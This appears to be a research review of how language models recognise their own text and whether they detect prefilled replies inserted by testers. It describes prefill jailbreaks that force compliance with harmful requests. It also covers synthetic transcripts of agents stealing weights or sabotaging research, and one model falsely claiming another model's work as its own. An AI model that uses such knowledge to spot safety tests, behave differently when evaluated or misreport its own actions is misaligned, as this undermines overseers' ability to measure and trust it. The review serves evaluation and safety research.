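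G. presents the likelihood-ratio test as speculation. The evidence is correlational, comes from one model, and uses entropies instead of the log-likelihood ratios themselves. He also found that Llama-3.1-70B is good at recognising famous human authors from short passages, and that it seems to use some of the same layers and token positions for this as for recognising its own text. If that holds up, self-recognition may be a special case of author recognition.

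### Cues outside the wording

In another experiment, G. found the main direction in which the model's activations vary with the entropy of its next prediction, then shifted the activations along that direction in the first 29 of the network's 80 layers. A strong shift towards low entropy made the model label nearly every summary as its own, including those written by people, while a strong shift towards high entropy made it label nearly all of them as not its own.

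Surprisingly, the push had to be applied to the tokens before the summary. Applying it to those tokens alone had much the same effect, raising the probability that the model claimed human summaries as its own from 0.16 to 0.71. Applying it only to the summary never made the model claim human text, and a strong push in either direction made the model deny writing its own summaries. So entropy-related activations can control the answer, but mainly by changing the model's state before it reads the summary. With only 40 summaries, the experiment can't show how the model compares one text with another.

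Models also tend to label text as their own when they judge it to be good. St. Amand and colleagues estimate that the difference in strength between two models, as rated by human voters, explains 23% to 34% of the variation in how well each model recognises its own text. Code leaves less room for a personal style, and the remaining signal is faint. *Style, Not Self* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 49% and 58% when models judged single pieces of code. Grok scored highest, labelling 89% of its own code and 72% of code from other sources as its own.

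Within a conversation, a model may not need the wording to recognize its own messages, because chat markers show whose turn each message is. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* isolates this cue by placing the same message in the assistant's turn, the user's turn or the system prompt, and asking each of 25 open models who wrote it. Seven models could tell from the placement whether the message was their own. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gave "you" a probability of 0.77 when the message was in the assistant's turn and at most 0.07 when it was elsewhere.

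The researchers then identified the eight directions at each layer along which the activations for the assistant's and user's versions differed most. In six of the seven models, one of them in two modes, they replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. The models almost entirely stopped claiming to have written the message. The reverse change made all of them more likely to claim a message from the user. The wording was identical throughout, so these models were relying on the marker. A model that relies on the marker will also claim words that someone else has put in its turn.

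## Does a model become more certain when it continues its own text?

G. and Lindsey measured how certain models are of each next token as they read. Large post-trained models were more certain when the text so far was their own, but base models were not. The difference was modest when the format and subject stayed the same, and part of it seems to come from how a model reacts to unexpected words.

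On one common view, a base model is a simulator, which predicts what many possible characters would write without being any of them. G. and Lindsey were testing their suggestion that post-training moves the model towards "enaction", in which it treats the Assistant's words as its own actions and takes into account that they will become its future input. Such a model might settle on a course early, so lower entropy on its own text would fit this idea. Familiarity with its own kind of writing could also explain the lower entropy, and most of the experiments can't distinguish between the two.

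### Chat replies and web pages

The most striking figures come from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. If only two tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.02 nats would mean one had a probability of about 99.7%. An entropy of 1.74 nats is equivalent to choosing among almost six equally likely tokens.

Besides having a different author from the web pages, the replies had chat markers around them, followed a question and were written in an assistant's explanatory style. Another assistant's answer to the same question would probably also have been easier to predict than a web page.

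G. and Lindsey also compared entropy on the two sides of simulated conversations. Five post-trained models each played the assistant, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct played the user. Entropy was considerably lower in the assistant's turns for all five, but those turns again differed from the user's in both role and author, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

Researchers already knew that post-training lowers entropy, an effect they call entropy collapse. Yang and colleagues, for example, measured a two- to fivefold drop in the number of plausible next tokens. The web-page figure shows that the collapse depends heavily on context, although most work treats it as a general loss of diversity. The same model still has many plausible next tokens when it reads ordinary prose without chat markers.

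### Five models answer the same questions

To isolate authorship, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 open-ended questions, such as "What is consciousness?" and "How do vaccines work?" The models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and assistants from the Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families, with between 27 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers then fed all the answers to Llama and recorded its entropy after each token. (The network does the same computation whether it is reading or writing, so finished answers serve as well as new ones.)

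Each answer appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or in plain text without chat markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats. Putting an answer in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, no matter who wrote it. The entropy gap between Llama's own answers and the others was also largest in the assistant's turn.

To check whether Llama's text was simply easy to predict, the researchers repeated the test in the assistant format with each of the five models as the reader. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If each reader's lowest score fell on one of the five writers at random, the chance of this result would be 1 in 3,125. On one question, Llama and Qwen gave similar-sounding replies, yet each still continued its own with more confidence.

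The entropy at each position doesn't depend on which token comes next, so the lower entropy here means the predictions themselves became sharper. A gap in surprisal would be less interesting, since a model usually assigns higher probability to its own samples than to another model's.

When Llama's base model read the same answers, its entropy was nearly the same for all five writers, and the format made only a modest difference. This is good evidence that post-training produces the effect, but weaker evidence about whether base models recognise their own text, because the "own" answers came from the post-trained Llama.

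The paper's headline claim is that entropy is 3 to 4 times lower on a model's own text, across model families and sizes. This factor most likely comes from comparing assistant turns with user turns. It can't describe the controlled comparison at every size, because the gap there is close to zero for models of about 2 billion parameters. That gap grows steadily through the 8-billion and 30-billion classes and reaches 0.1 to 0.4 nats at 70 billion, which is equivalent to the model having between a tenth and a third fewer equally likely options when it reads its own text.

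The apparent trend with size is based on only two or three models in each size class. The comparison texts also came from the same large assistants for every model, so the probably clumsier answers of a 2-billion-parameter model were compared with those of models more than ten times its size. That difference in quality could have hidden a real preference by the smaller model for its own style.

Each model still had its lowest entropy on its own text when all five were asked to write and read as a pirate, or all as a scientist. When Llama read its own text, entropy was lower if it read and wrote as the same character than as different ones, and lowest if it did both as the ordinary Assistant. G. and Lindsey conclude that entropy depends on both how probable the text is under the model and how much the model has been trained on text of that kind.

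This could explain the whole effect without the model recognizing the text as its own. A decisive test would use text written by someone else that is just as probable and familiar to the model as its own text. If entropy were still higher on that text than on the model's own, familiarity could not fully explain the effect.

### How the effect appears during training

The developers of OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, released copies from several points in its training. G. and Lindsey used four of them: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The table compares each version's entropy on its own answers with its average entropy on the five assistants' answers.

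| Version | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or plain text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | About the same | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening |

SFT thus produces an effect that depends on the assistant's marker. DPO extends it to text without the marker, and RLVR increases it everywhere.

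A weakness of this design is that each version read answers it had just written, so the text changed along with the model. If DPO makes a model write more plainly and regularly, its entropy on its own answers will fall even if it reads text exactly as before. The five assistants' answers stayed the same, which controls for a general change in how the model reads but not for a change in what it writes. Having each version read the answers of all four versions would separate the two explanations, as the exchange among the five models did.

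G. and Lindsey were surprised that SFT and DPO were enough to produce the effect, because both usually train on text the model didn't write. But a model that has learned to imitate a set of examples will write in their style, so the examples resemble the text it will later produce. The training covers only the assistant's turns, which could explain why the effect first appears there.

They propose that the effect then reinforces itself. Post-training makes the model more confident in assistant-style text, so more of the tokens it samples are unsurprising. Even a base model becomes more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens, so entropy falls further. This would fit the effect of assistant-style openings that Yang and colleagues found in base models.

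Evidence from distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's predictions, also suggests that the source of the training text matters less than one might think. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, learned from larger Qwen3 assistants. The researchers separately varied whether the student trained on its own completions and how they measured its error, then recorded its entropy as it solved maths problems.

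The choice of error measure affected entropy two to three times as much as the choice of training text. Entropy was lowest with reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalises the student for giving probability to tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely. The student can reduce this penalty by dropping doubtful options. Training the student on its own completions slightly raised entropy, if anything. Each curve comes from a single training run, and the experiments measured overall certainty, not the gap between a model's own text and other text. Still, they show that a model doesn't need to train on its own text to become very certain when it writes.

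The source of the text can matter more in reinforcement learning. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) reports that entropy fell over the course of a response when every update used fresh text from the current model. Entropy rose instead when the researchers used each batch for several updates, so that later updates learned from text by a slightly older version of the model. Even a small mismatch between the model in training and the model that wrote the text can therefore reverse the pattern. Developers often reuse batches to save compute, which may be one reason why models differ.

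### How surprising words change the next prediction

A model could respond differently to its own words simply because it assigns them higher probability than other text. G. and Lindsey tested this possibility by changing a single token.

They gave the model a fixed context and noted the entropy of its next prediction, H. Next they added one token and measured the entropy of the following prediction, H′. They repeated this with tokens from 20 places in the model's ranking, from its first choice to much less likely ones. The context never changed, so any difference in H′ had to come from the added token. If S is the surprise of that token, the results roughly fit a straight line:

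(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

The left side is the proportional change in entropy. The fraction on the right measures how far the token's surprise exceeded H, the expected surprise of a sampled token. The number *a* is the model's sensitivity to that excess, and β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

The researchers fitted the line to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in chat, to the same model reading web text, and to the base model reading web text. The sensitivity *a* was similar in all three cases, but β was strongly negative in chat and close to zero in the other two.

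Suppose that H is 0.5 nats, *a* is 0.3, and β is −0.4 in chat and 0 elsewhere. (These values are made up to show how the formula works.)

| Surprise of the added token | Next entropy in chat | Next entropy elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 nats | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 nats (as expected) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 nats | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A token of average surprise leaves entropy unchanged outside chat but cuts it by 40% in chat. In chat, entropy falls unless the token's surprise is at least about 1.17 nats, more than twice the model's expected surprise.

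The two terms help explain why format and authorship had separate effects in the earlier experiment. Under plain sampling, S − H averages zero on a model's own text, so the first term has no average effect on entropy. Another writer's words usually have higher surprisal than the model's own samples would, so the term raises entropy. The β term reflects the chat format and would lower entropy regardless of who supplied the token.

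A β as low as −0.4 can't hold throughout a reply, because under the formula entropy would fall below 1% of its starting value within ten tokens. G. and Lindsey took their chat measurements at the start of the reply, and the web passages had no such starting point. Some of the difference in β may therefore come from position rather than from the chat format as a whole.

It is also unclear which part of the format matters. *The Price of Format* (2025), which links chat templates to less varied output, compares the full template with two reduced versions to separate the possible causes. One keeps the layout but replaces the special markers with meaningless ones, and the other keeps only plain labels such as "User". Measuring β with the same versions would show whether β depends on the markers themselves.

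Yang and colleagues found a related effect over longer stretches of text, where the number of plausible next tokens usually falls as the model writes. When they replaced part of the preceding text with something unexpected, the number rose again for a while. They attribute the usual decline to the model reading its own earlier output, and say that post-training mainly affects how low the number starts and how steeply it falls.

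A model also adapts to a foreign style. G. had Llama answer a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant, then fed it the same answers with an ordinary assistant's system prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, the model's average surprise was two to three times as high as under the matching persona prompt. By token 80, most of that gap had closed. The experiment measured surprise, not entropy, but it suggests that a short foreign passage should affect a model more per token than a long one in a consistent voice.

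### Steering the surprise signal

To find out whether the model uses an internal record of surprise, G. and Lindsey grouped its activations by how surprising the latest token had been and averaged each group. The averages formed a smooth curve from low to high surprise. They pushed the activations in the first 40 of Llama's 80 layers towards different points on that curve. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. Entropy shifted by about as much as the range of surprise values they steered across.

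Repeating the procedure with entropy instead of surprise had almost no effect. The activations clearly contained the model's current entropy, but steering that signal across a range of 0.93 nats changed the entropy of the model's predictions by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. So the surprise signal influences how certain the model is, but this entropy signal seems to be mostly a by-product. The researchers haven't traced the steps between surprise and the final prediction, and they expect other causes to contribute.

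The activations also differed with authorship in a way the formula doesn't cover. The directions that encode surprise and entropy in the base model were nearly at right angles to those in the post-trained model when it was writing chat replies. The chat format could explain much of that, so G. and Lindsey ran a control that kept the same model and conversations but replaced the assistant's replies with ones by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions were still almost as far apart. This is some of their best evidence that the network processes its own text differently. However, the replacement replies came from a far smaller model, and a closer match in quality would have made the control stronger.

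### A topic chosen before the first word

G. and Lindsey also looked for signs that a post-trained model plans its reply in advance, using eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt left the topic open ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and the other named it ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The other pairs covered topics such as sports, chemical elements and philosophers.

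G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at a temperature of 1. In all eight cases, the post-trained Llama's replies concentrated on fewer topics than its base model's did, and a larger share were about the most common topic. They describe this as committing to a topic before the first word, but the counts show only that the model has strong preferences. A model that chose its topic halfway through the first sentence would produce the same counts if it nearly always chose the same one.

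In the next experiment, the researchers took the opening of the model's own reply to the specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and inserted it at the start of the reply to either the specific or the open prompt. The model would have written this opening anyway after the specific prompt, but after the open prompt it forced a topic the model probably would not have chosen. They then measured entropy over the rest of the reply, up to token 300.

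The post-trained model's entropy was higher after the open prompt in every pair, which fits the idea that the inserted topic conflicted with a plan. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open prompt. (One sentence in the paper gives these results the other way round, but the chart's caption and the paper's own argument support this version.)

The difference between the prompts complicates the comparison. "Describe haggis" gives the model more guidance than "Think of a food", so the reply to it might be more predictable even without any plan. The base model's opposite result is only partial evidence against this explanation, since a base model may hardly treat the prompt as an instruction. G. and Lindsey suggest that, in the base model, the inserted words narrow down an open reply. That explains why the words would lower entropy after the open prompt, but not why entropy would be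 lower there than after the specific prompt. Also inserting the model's favourite food after the open prompt would be useful, because it would keep the prompt the same and remove only the conflict.

### Reports take another route

When asked, Llama can sometimes report that someone else wrote the beginning of its reply. G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance of this, then had it answer a question, analyse its answer and give a verdict. The verdict could plausibly draw on the same surprise signal as entropy does. They tested this by editing the model's stored record of the prompt.

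As a transformer processes a token, each layer stores two lists of numbers for it, called a key and a value. Earlier text influences later tokens through these lists. The full collection is the key–value cache, and researchers can replace the part that belongs to the prompt without changing anything else. Here they replaced the entries for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis", and did the same for the other prompt pairs.

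In the first version, the model had chosen its own topic and nobody had tampered with its reply. After the swap, its stored prompt pointed to haggis while its reply was about some other food, so the model wrongly said that someone had inserted the opening. The researchers got this false report in all eight pairs, but the point at which they had to make the swap varied, and swapping at the first token worked in only five.

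The second version started with a real insertion. In the five pairs where short insertions reliably triggered detection, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Replacing the prompt with one that matched the inserted words made them look intended, and the probability fell below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth, the chemical element.

The swap worked even after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then the model had already processed every word of the answer and recorded any surprise it caused, and the swap changed none of that. So the verdict can't rest only on that recorded surprise. The model seems to compare the answer with the prompt when the question comes up.

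G. and Lindsey then split the effect of the swap into two parts. Keeping only the part along the model's surprise and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, while keeping the rest flipped it, as the full swap had. They conclude that explicit detection does not use the surprise and entropy signals. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the test supports, because the swap supplies information about a topic, and one wouldn't expect "haggis" to be stored along directions that encode entropy. The model could still turn a mismatch between topic and answer into something like surprise later.

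G.'s work on pasted summaries suggests that entropy and the model's verdicts about authorship are less separate than they look. Shifting activations along an entropy-related direction in the same Llama model could make it claim or deny writing almost any summary. About 90% of that effect came from a component that tracks a running average of entropy over the preceding text. The task was different, since the model had no earlier prompt of its own to compare with. A model may well check text against its plan when it has one and rely more on such general signals when it doesn't. Either way, a verdict about an inserted opening can change while entropy along the answer stays the same, so neither can substitute for the other as a test of recognition.

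### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of the detailed experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024, and the comparisons between models used others of about the same age. The prompts were short, general questions, and G. and Lindsey did not study agent tasks. They consider this omission important because nobody knows how the effect behaves when the author of the text changes every few lines.

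Later work tests newer models on a narrower question. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* places the same message in the assistant, user and system turns and compares the models' next-token predictions along it. In the seven models that could identify which messages were theirs, predictions in the assistant turn typically differed from those in the user and system turns about five times as much as those two differed from each other. In the twelve models with no internal mark for their own role, the ratio was about 0.5.

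These figures measure how far the predictions changed, not whether they became more certain, so they don't replicate the entropy result. They do show that the assistant's turn affects some current models far more than others. In Qwen3.8-27B, some of the effect depends on an empty reasoning block that the template normally adds to the assistant's earlier messages. Without that block, and with reasoning switched off, the probability that the model claimed its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

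Two earlier Qwen models have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B but lack the internal mark, so training must have produced the mark. The researchers suspect reinforcement learning on agent tasks, where a model does better if it distinguishes its own actions from what it reads. In OLMo-3, supervised fine-tuning alone tied lower entropy to the assistant's turn, though that result comes from a different measure and model. Running both tests on checkpoints from before and after agent training would show whether the mark and the drop in entropy develop together.

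## Do models notice when their earlier replies were written by someone else?

When researchers ask directly, some models can tell that someone else wrote their earlier replies, and the Claude models do this best in most tests. Models almost never mention it unprompted, although they often abandon a position that someone else has inserted. Most of these experiments use prefills, so the chat markers don't show who wrote the text, and the model has to notice something wrong with the words themselves.

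### Why safety tests insert text

Researchers often want to know how a model behaves in situations it seldom reaches by itself. For example, they might want to know whether an AI agent that has begun copying its own weights to an outside server would continue. Waiting for an agent to start could take thousands of runs, so it is much quicker to write a history in which it has already started, place that history in the assistant's turns and let the model continue. Researchers also use prewritten assistant text, called prefills, to study jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety training. A model that would normally refuse a request may comply if its reply already begins "Sure, here is".

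The results are hard to interpret if the model can tell that the history isn't its own. If it stops copying the weights, it may have corrected its behaviour, which is what the researchers hoped to measure, or it may have noticed that it never took the earlier steps. A model that stops only for the second reason would pass the test but still continue misconduct it had begun itself.

### A test with harmless preferences

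Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, set out to measure how often models notice. They began with everyday choices, such as tea or coffee, because a model may reject harmful text simply for being harmful. GPT-5 wrote thousands of these questions, and the researchers kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Each question had seven rewordings, and the researchers used it with a model only if that model chose the same option every time. Eight models had enough stable preferences, with 346 to 673 usable questions each.

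The researchers then tampered with the assistant's side of the conversation in three ways. In "thinking" tampering, they inserted unfinished reasoning, which the model continued before answering. In "direct-answer" tampering, they inserted roughly the first 25 words of the answer, stopping mid-sentence. In "past-round" tampering, they inserted a complete earlier reply, and the user then asked for a final choice. The inserted text was either for or against the model's usual preference.

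To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether it had written all the earlier text attributed to it, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final position differed from the one in the inserted text.

When the inserted reasoning argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted it 48.6% of the time and detected the tampering with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Since it never flagged an untampered reply, this means it caught about a third of the tampered ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 89% of inserted reasoning and 66% of inserted openings, and falsely flagged at most 4% of untampered replies. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost no tampering.

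The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did one of the two without the other when the inserted text opposed its preference.

| Type of tampering | Detected | Detected but went along | Resisted but did not detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past round | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. In one past-round trial, the inserted reply favoured a manicured lawn. Opus 4.5 then chose a wildflower garden, treating the lawn as its own earlier choice and explaining that its first answer had leaned towards convention. When asked about tampering, it said that all the text was its own.

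### Style and stance

Wang and colleagues had four other models reword the inserted text without changing its argument, to find out what detection depends on. Rewording multiplied Opus 4.5's odds of detection by 4.7, so if it caught 20% of the original texts, it would catch about 54% of the reworded ones. The effect was larger for the other two Claude models. When the inserted text argued against the model's preference, the odds of detection were multiplied by only about 1.7.

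Inserted text that opposed the model's preference raised the odds of resistance in all eight models, by a factor of 6.5 to 32, while rewording had no consistent effect. So at least in the Claude models, detection depends mainly on style, and resistance mainly on stance. In Gemini 3 Flash, however, rewording had no effect on detection, while an opposing stance raised the odds of detection by a factor of 3.7.

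Before the rewording, the tested model had written the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for a particular option, so the text that Opus 4.5 identified as foreign was in one sense its own. When the researchers gave the model five of its ordinary replies to imitate while writing the insertions, detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34% to 6% for inserted reasoning, from 35% to zero for inserted openings and from 9% to zero for earlier replies. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89% to 4% on inserted reasoning. These models seem to judge whether a text resembles their normal replies in such a conversation, and a good imitation removes most of the evidence.

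Models sometimes miss insertions because the difference is too small. Wang and colleagues also rewrote the insertions as pirate talk, all-caps shouting and a cutesy internet dialect. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of the texts in capitals but 96% of those in the dialect. Other models accepted nearly anything, and DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 pirate texts. Such extreme styles may also draw a model into role-play, in which case its failure to object is weak evidence of what it could detect.

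A separate test used 331 questions about power-seeking, deception and ordinary morality. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting inserted text fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or described the inserted text as its own mistake. Even when it strongly rejected the text's content, it almost never concluded that someone else had written it.

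### How much the question matters

The figures above are from tests in which the model had to answer immediately. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning reached 96%, and under the strongest prompting it detected 95% of cases. Detection fell in every condition when the question didn't mention a "prefill attack".

Warning the model at the start raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points. In past-round trials without any tampering, it also raised the share in which the model departed from its own earlier answer, from 1% to 12%. G. and Lindsey gave Llama a similar prompt, which listed signs to look for, such as an abrupt change of style. These results show what a model can detect when it is looking for tampering, which it may not do in an ordinary safety test.

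When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, usually a visible tag marking the reasoning. The tag was there because closed models don't let outsiders write in their hidden reasoning, so the researchers had opened a reasoning section in the visible reply. The tag alone can't account for the detections, because the untampered replies that Wang and colleagues print for comparison have it too, and a balanced accuracy of 96% means the model rarely flagged untampered replies.

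### Misconduct the model did not commit

Wang and colleagues next used 500 synthetic transcripts in which AI agents steal model weights, sabotage research or access data without permission. They cut off each transcript just before one of the agent's later misdeeds and let the tested model take the next step. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct about 94% of the time and the much older Claude 3 Haiku about 58%. The researchers then asked the models whether they had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 correctly answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

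That figure has no matched control. The researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really done such things, because it is hard to get a model to do them. A model that denied all serious misconduct, including its own, would score just as well. The researchers also asked the question after the model had acted, so its answer doesn't show that awareness of the prefill influenced its behaviour.

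Newer models generally did better at avoiding further misconduct. Wang and colleagues list four possible reasons: the models may be more inclined to correct course, or better at recognising misconduct, detecting prefills, or recognising when they are being tested. The test is meant to measure only the first, but a developer could not tell from improved scores which of the four had changed.

### Ordinary transcripts and misleading cues

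Harmless transcripts allow a fairer comparison, because each model can produce its own. Wang and colleagues collected transcripts from six models on software bugs, simulated agent tasks and everyday chats, then asked each model which ones were its own. When testing a Claude model, they left out transcripts by other Claude models. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the models, first with a plain question and then with one that explained prefills and listed signs of them.

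| Model | Software bugs | Agent tasks | Chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% / 77% | 50% / 73% | 52% / 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% / 86% | 49% / 63% | 50% / 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% / 58% | 73% / 78% | 74% / 73% |

Opus 4.5 did well on software and no better than chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. A stable sense of authorship should not depend so heavily on the task. The wording of the question also changed which model scored highest.

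Some of the cues had nothing to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim software work as their own when it had succeeded. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed a bug and the tests passed, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work and wrote that it remembered the whole thought process. Opus 4.6 instead denied writing almost all software transcripts, including most of its own successful ones, so it would have scored excellently on a test that used only other models' transcripts.

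Another cue came from the testing software, which sometimes added a hidden tag containing a coded identifier to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded saved conversations. The tested model received the tag, but the viewer that researchers use to read transcripts didn't show it. Opus 4.5's responses cited the tag as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing the tag changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chats and by a smaller amount, in the opposite direction, on software transcripts. Anyone running such a test therefore needs to check the exact input the model received.

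### One replaced reply in a fixed conversation

In all those transcripts, the author affected the length, format and success of the work as well as the style. For a more controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections and made 14 versions of each. In most versions, they replaced one assistant reply with text from another source, usually one of six models. They showed the resulting 2,772 items to 14 models and asked each model to estimate the probability that a particular reply came from a different source than the other assistant replies.

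Opus 4.6 scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.80, and the next three models were also Claude models. GPT-5.2 scored 0.66. GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate the replaced replies as less suspicious than the originals.

This test controls the context well, but it no longer measures whether models recognise their own text, because the original replies came from the public collections. The task was to find the reply that didn't match the others. Some of the tested models had also written replacements. In one conversation about crime figures, the other assistant messages were short and casual, and the replacement was a formal list by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 85%, while GPT-4o-mini put it at 10%. Overall, how well a model did depended little on who wrote the replacement. This suggests that the models were sensitive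 to mismatched style and had no special ability to recognise a particular writer.

The researchers then replayed the conversations and asked the models to continue. Fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever raised it unprompted. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the researchers had inserted a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave this passage a 100% probability of tampering when asked, but ignored it when asked to continue.

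This silence is only partly reassuring for safety tests, because a model can change its behavior without mentioning the inserted text, as Opus 4.5 often did with the preference questions. But in this experiment the models also continued tampered and untampered conversations in much the same way, so most of them probably made little use of anything they may have detected.

### Planting a plan for an inserted word

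Most of these tests can't show whether a model relies only on the text or also on what it was about to write. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested the second possibility in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as their answer. In the next turn, he asked whether they had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. They usually said it was an accident.

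He then added a pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the forced word, while the model read the original sentence. To find the pattern, he recorded the activations just before the model replied to a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it.

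Several controls make this result more convincing. A pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did the right pattern when he added it after the forced word. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten it. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and peaked when he added the pattern slightly past the middle of the network.

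Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activations to decide whether it meant to say the word. G. and Lindsey's swap of Llama's stored prompt, described in the previous section, also suggests this. But instead of encoding a plan to say "bread", the planted pattern may make the sentence seem related to bread, so that the word seems a more likely answer when the model judges it afterwards. The model would use information from before the inserted word under either explanation, but it would be remembering an intention only if the pattern encoded a plan. Lindsey acknowledges that the mechanism could be shallow and that models still usually fail.

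### Disowning harmful replies

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten open Llama, Qwen and Gemma assistants with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models 1,085 harmful requests and started each reply with an opening designed to make the model comply. When the attack succeeded, they asked the model Lindsey's question, whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

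When the prefilled opening changed whether a model refused, the models still said they had intended the reply 25.3% of the time on average. To account for models that deny intending any reply, Nguyen and colleagues subtract this rate from the rate for untampered replies and call the difference the recognition gap. Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points. It said it had intended about 87% of its untampered replies and 13% of the prefilled ones. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

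A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises the source of the text. The untampered reply here was typically a refusal and the prefilled one was harmful, so a model could produce a large gap just by claiming replies it approves of and disowning the others. The models' stated reasons fit this explanation. Llama models most often cited their policies, Gemma models most often cited a failure of their safety protocols, and Qwen models mostly just said that they hadn't intended the reply.

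Nguyen and colleagues tested the link to refusal by editing the weights of six models to remove a direction from their activations. Earlier research had found that this direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones and helps produce refusals. After the edit, the recognition gap fell to within six percentage points of zero in all six models. Removing random directions also narrowed the gap in four models, though usually by less. Refusal therefore seems to account for much of the effect, but the edit may also have damaged something else that the answers rely on.

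When the opening was harmless and on an unrelated topic, the gap almost disappeared in the Qwen models, which suggests that they had been reacting to harm. In the two Gemma models tested this way, the gap stayed at least as large as before, so something other than harm must have contributed, perhaps the mismatch between the opening and the question.

The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?" instead of asking about intention, three of the Qwen models answered no almost every time, whether or not anyone had. One of them, Qwen3-14B, had often answered that it hadn't meant a reply. It had the largest gap on the intention question and none on the tampering question.

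Nguyen and colleagues trained nine of the models to claim untampered replies and disown prefilled ones. This widened the gap on the intention question in every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but did not improve results on the tampering question. Most of the trained models also became easier to attack with prefills, by as much as 29 percentage points. The researchers suspect this is because the same weights produce both the reply and the answer about it. They recommend a separate system to screen for harmful output, since a model's own report is unreliable.

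### Consequences for safety tests

Prefill awareness can make a model look safer than it is, but none of these experiments shows a model deliberately behaving well because it has spotted a prefill. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that good behaviour after a prefill has several possible causes, which the usual scores don't distinguish. Oversight protocols that edit or replace a model's output have a similar problem, because the model might learn from the changes how people are monitoring it.

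Wang and colleagues recommend that developers track the ability in new models. They also suggest reporting detection and resistance separately and making prefills more realistic. Imitating the model's usual replies looks like the most promising way to make prefills realistic, although the team tried it only on short texts about everyday preferences. Researchers could also compare how models that later flag the prefill behave with how the others do. If both groups behave alike, awareness is less likely to explain the result.

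The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several stronger ones. Later models are much better at identifying machine-written text, so they may well be better at spotting prefills too. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but a model can follow a prefill it has detected, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 5 is worse at detecting them.

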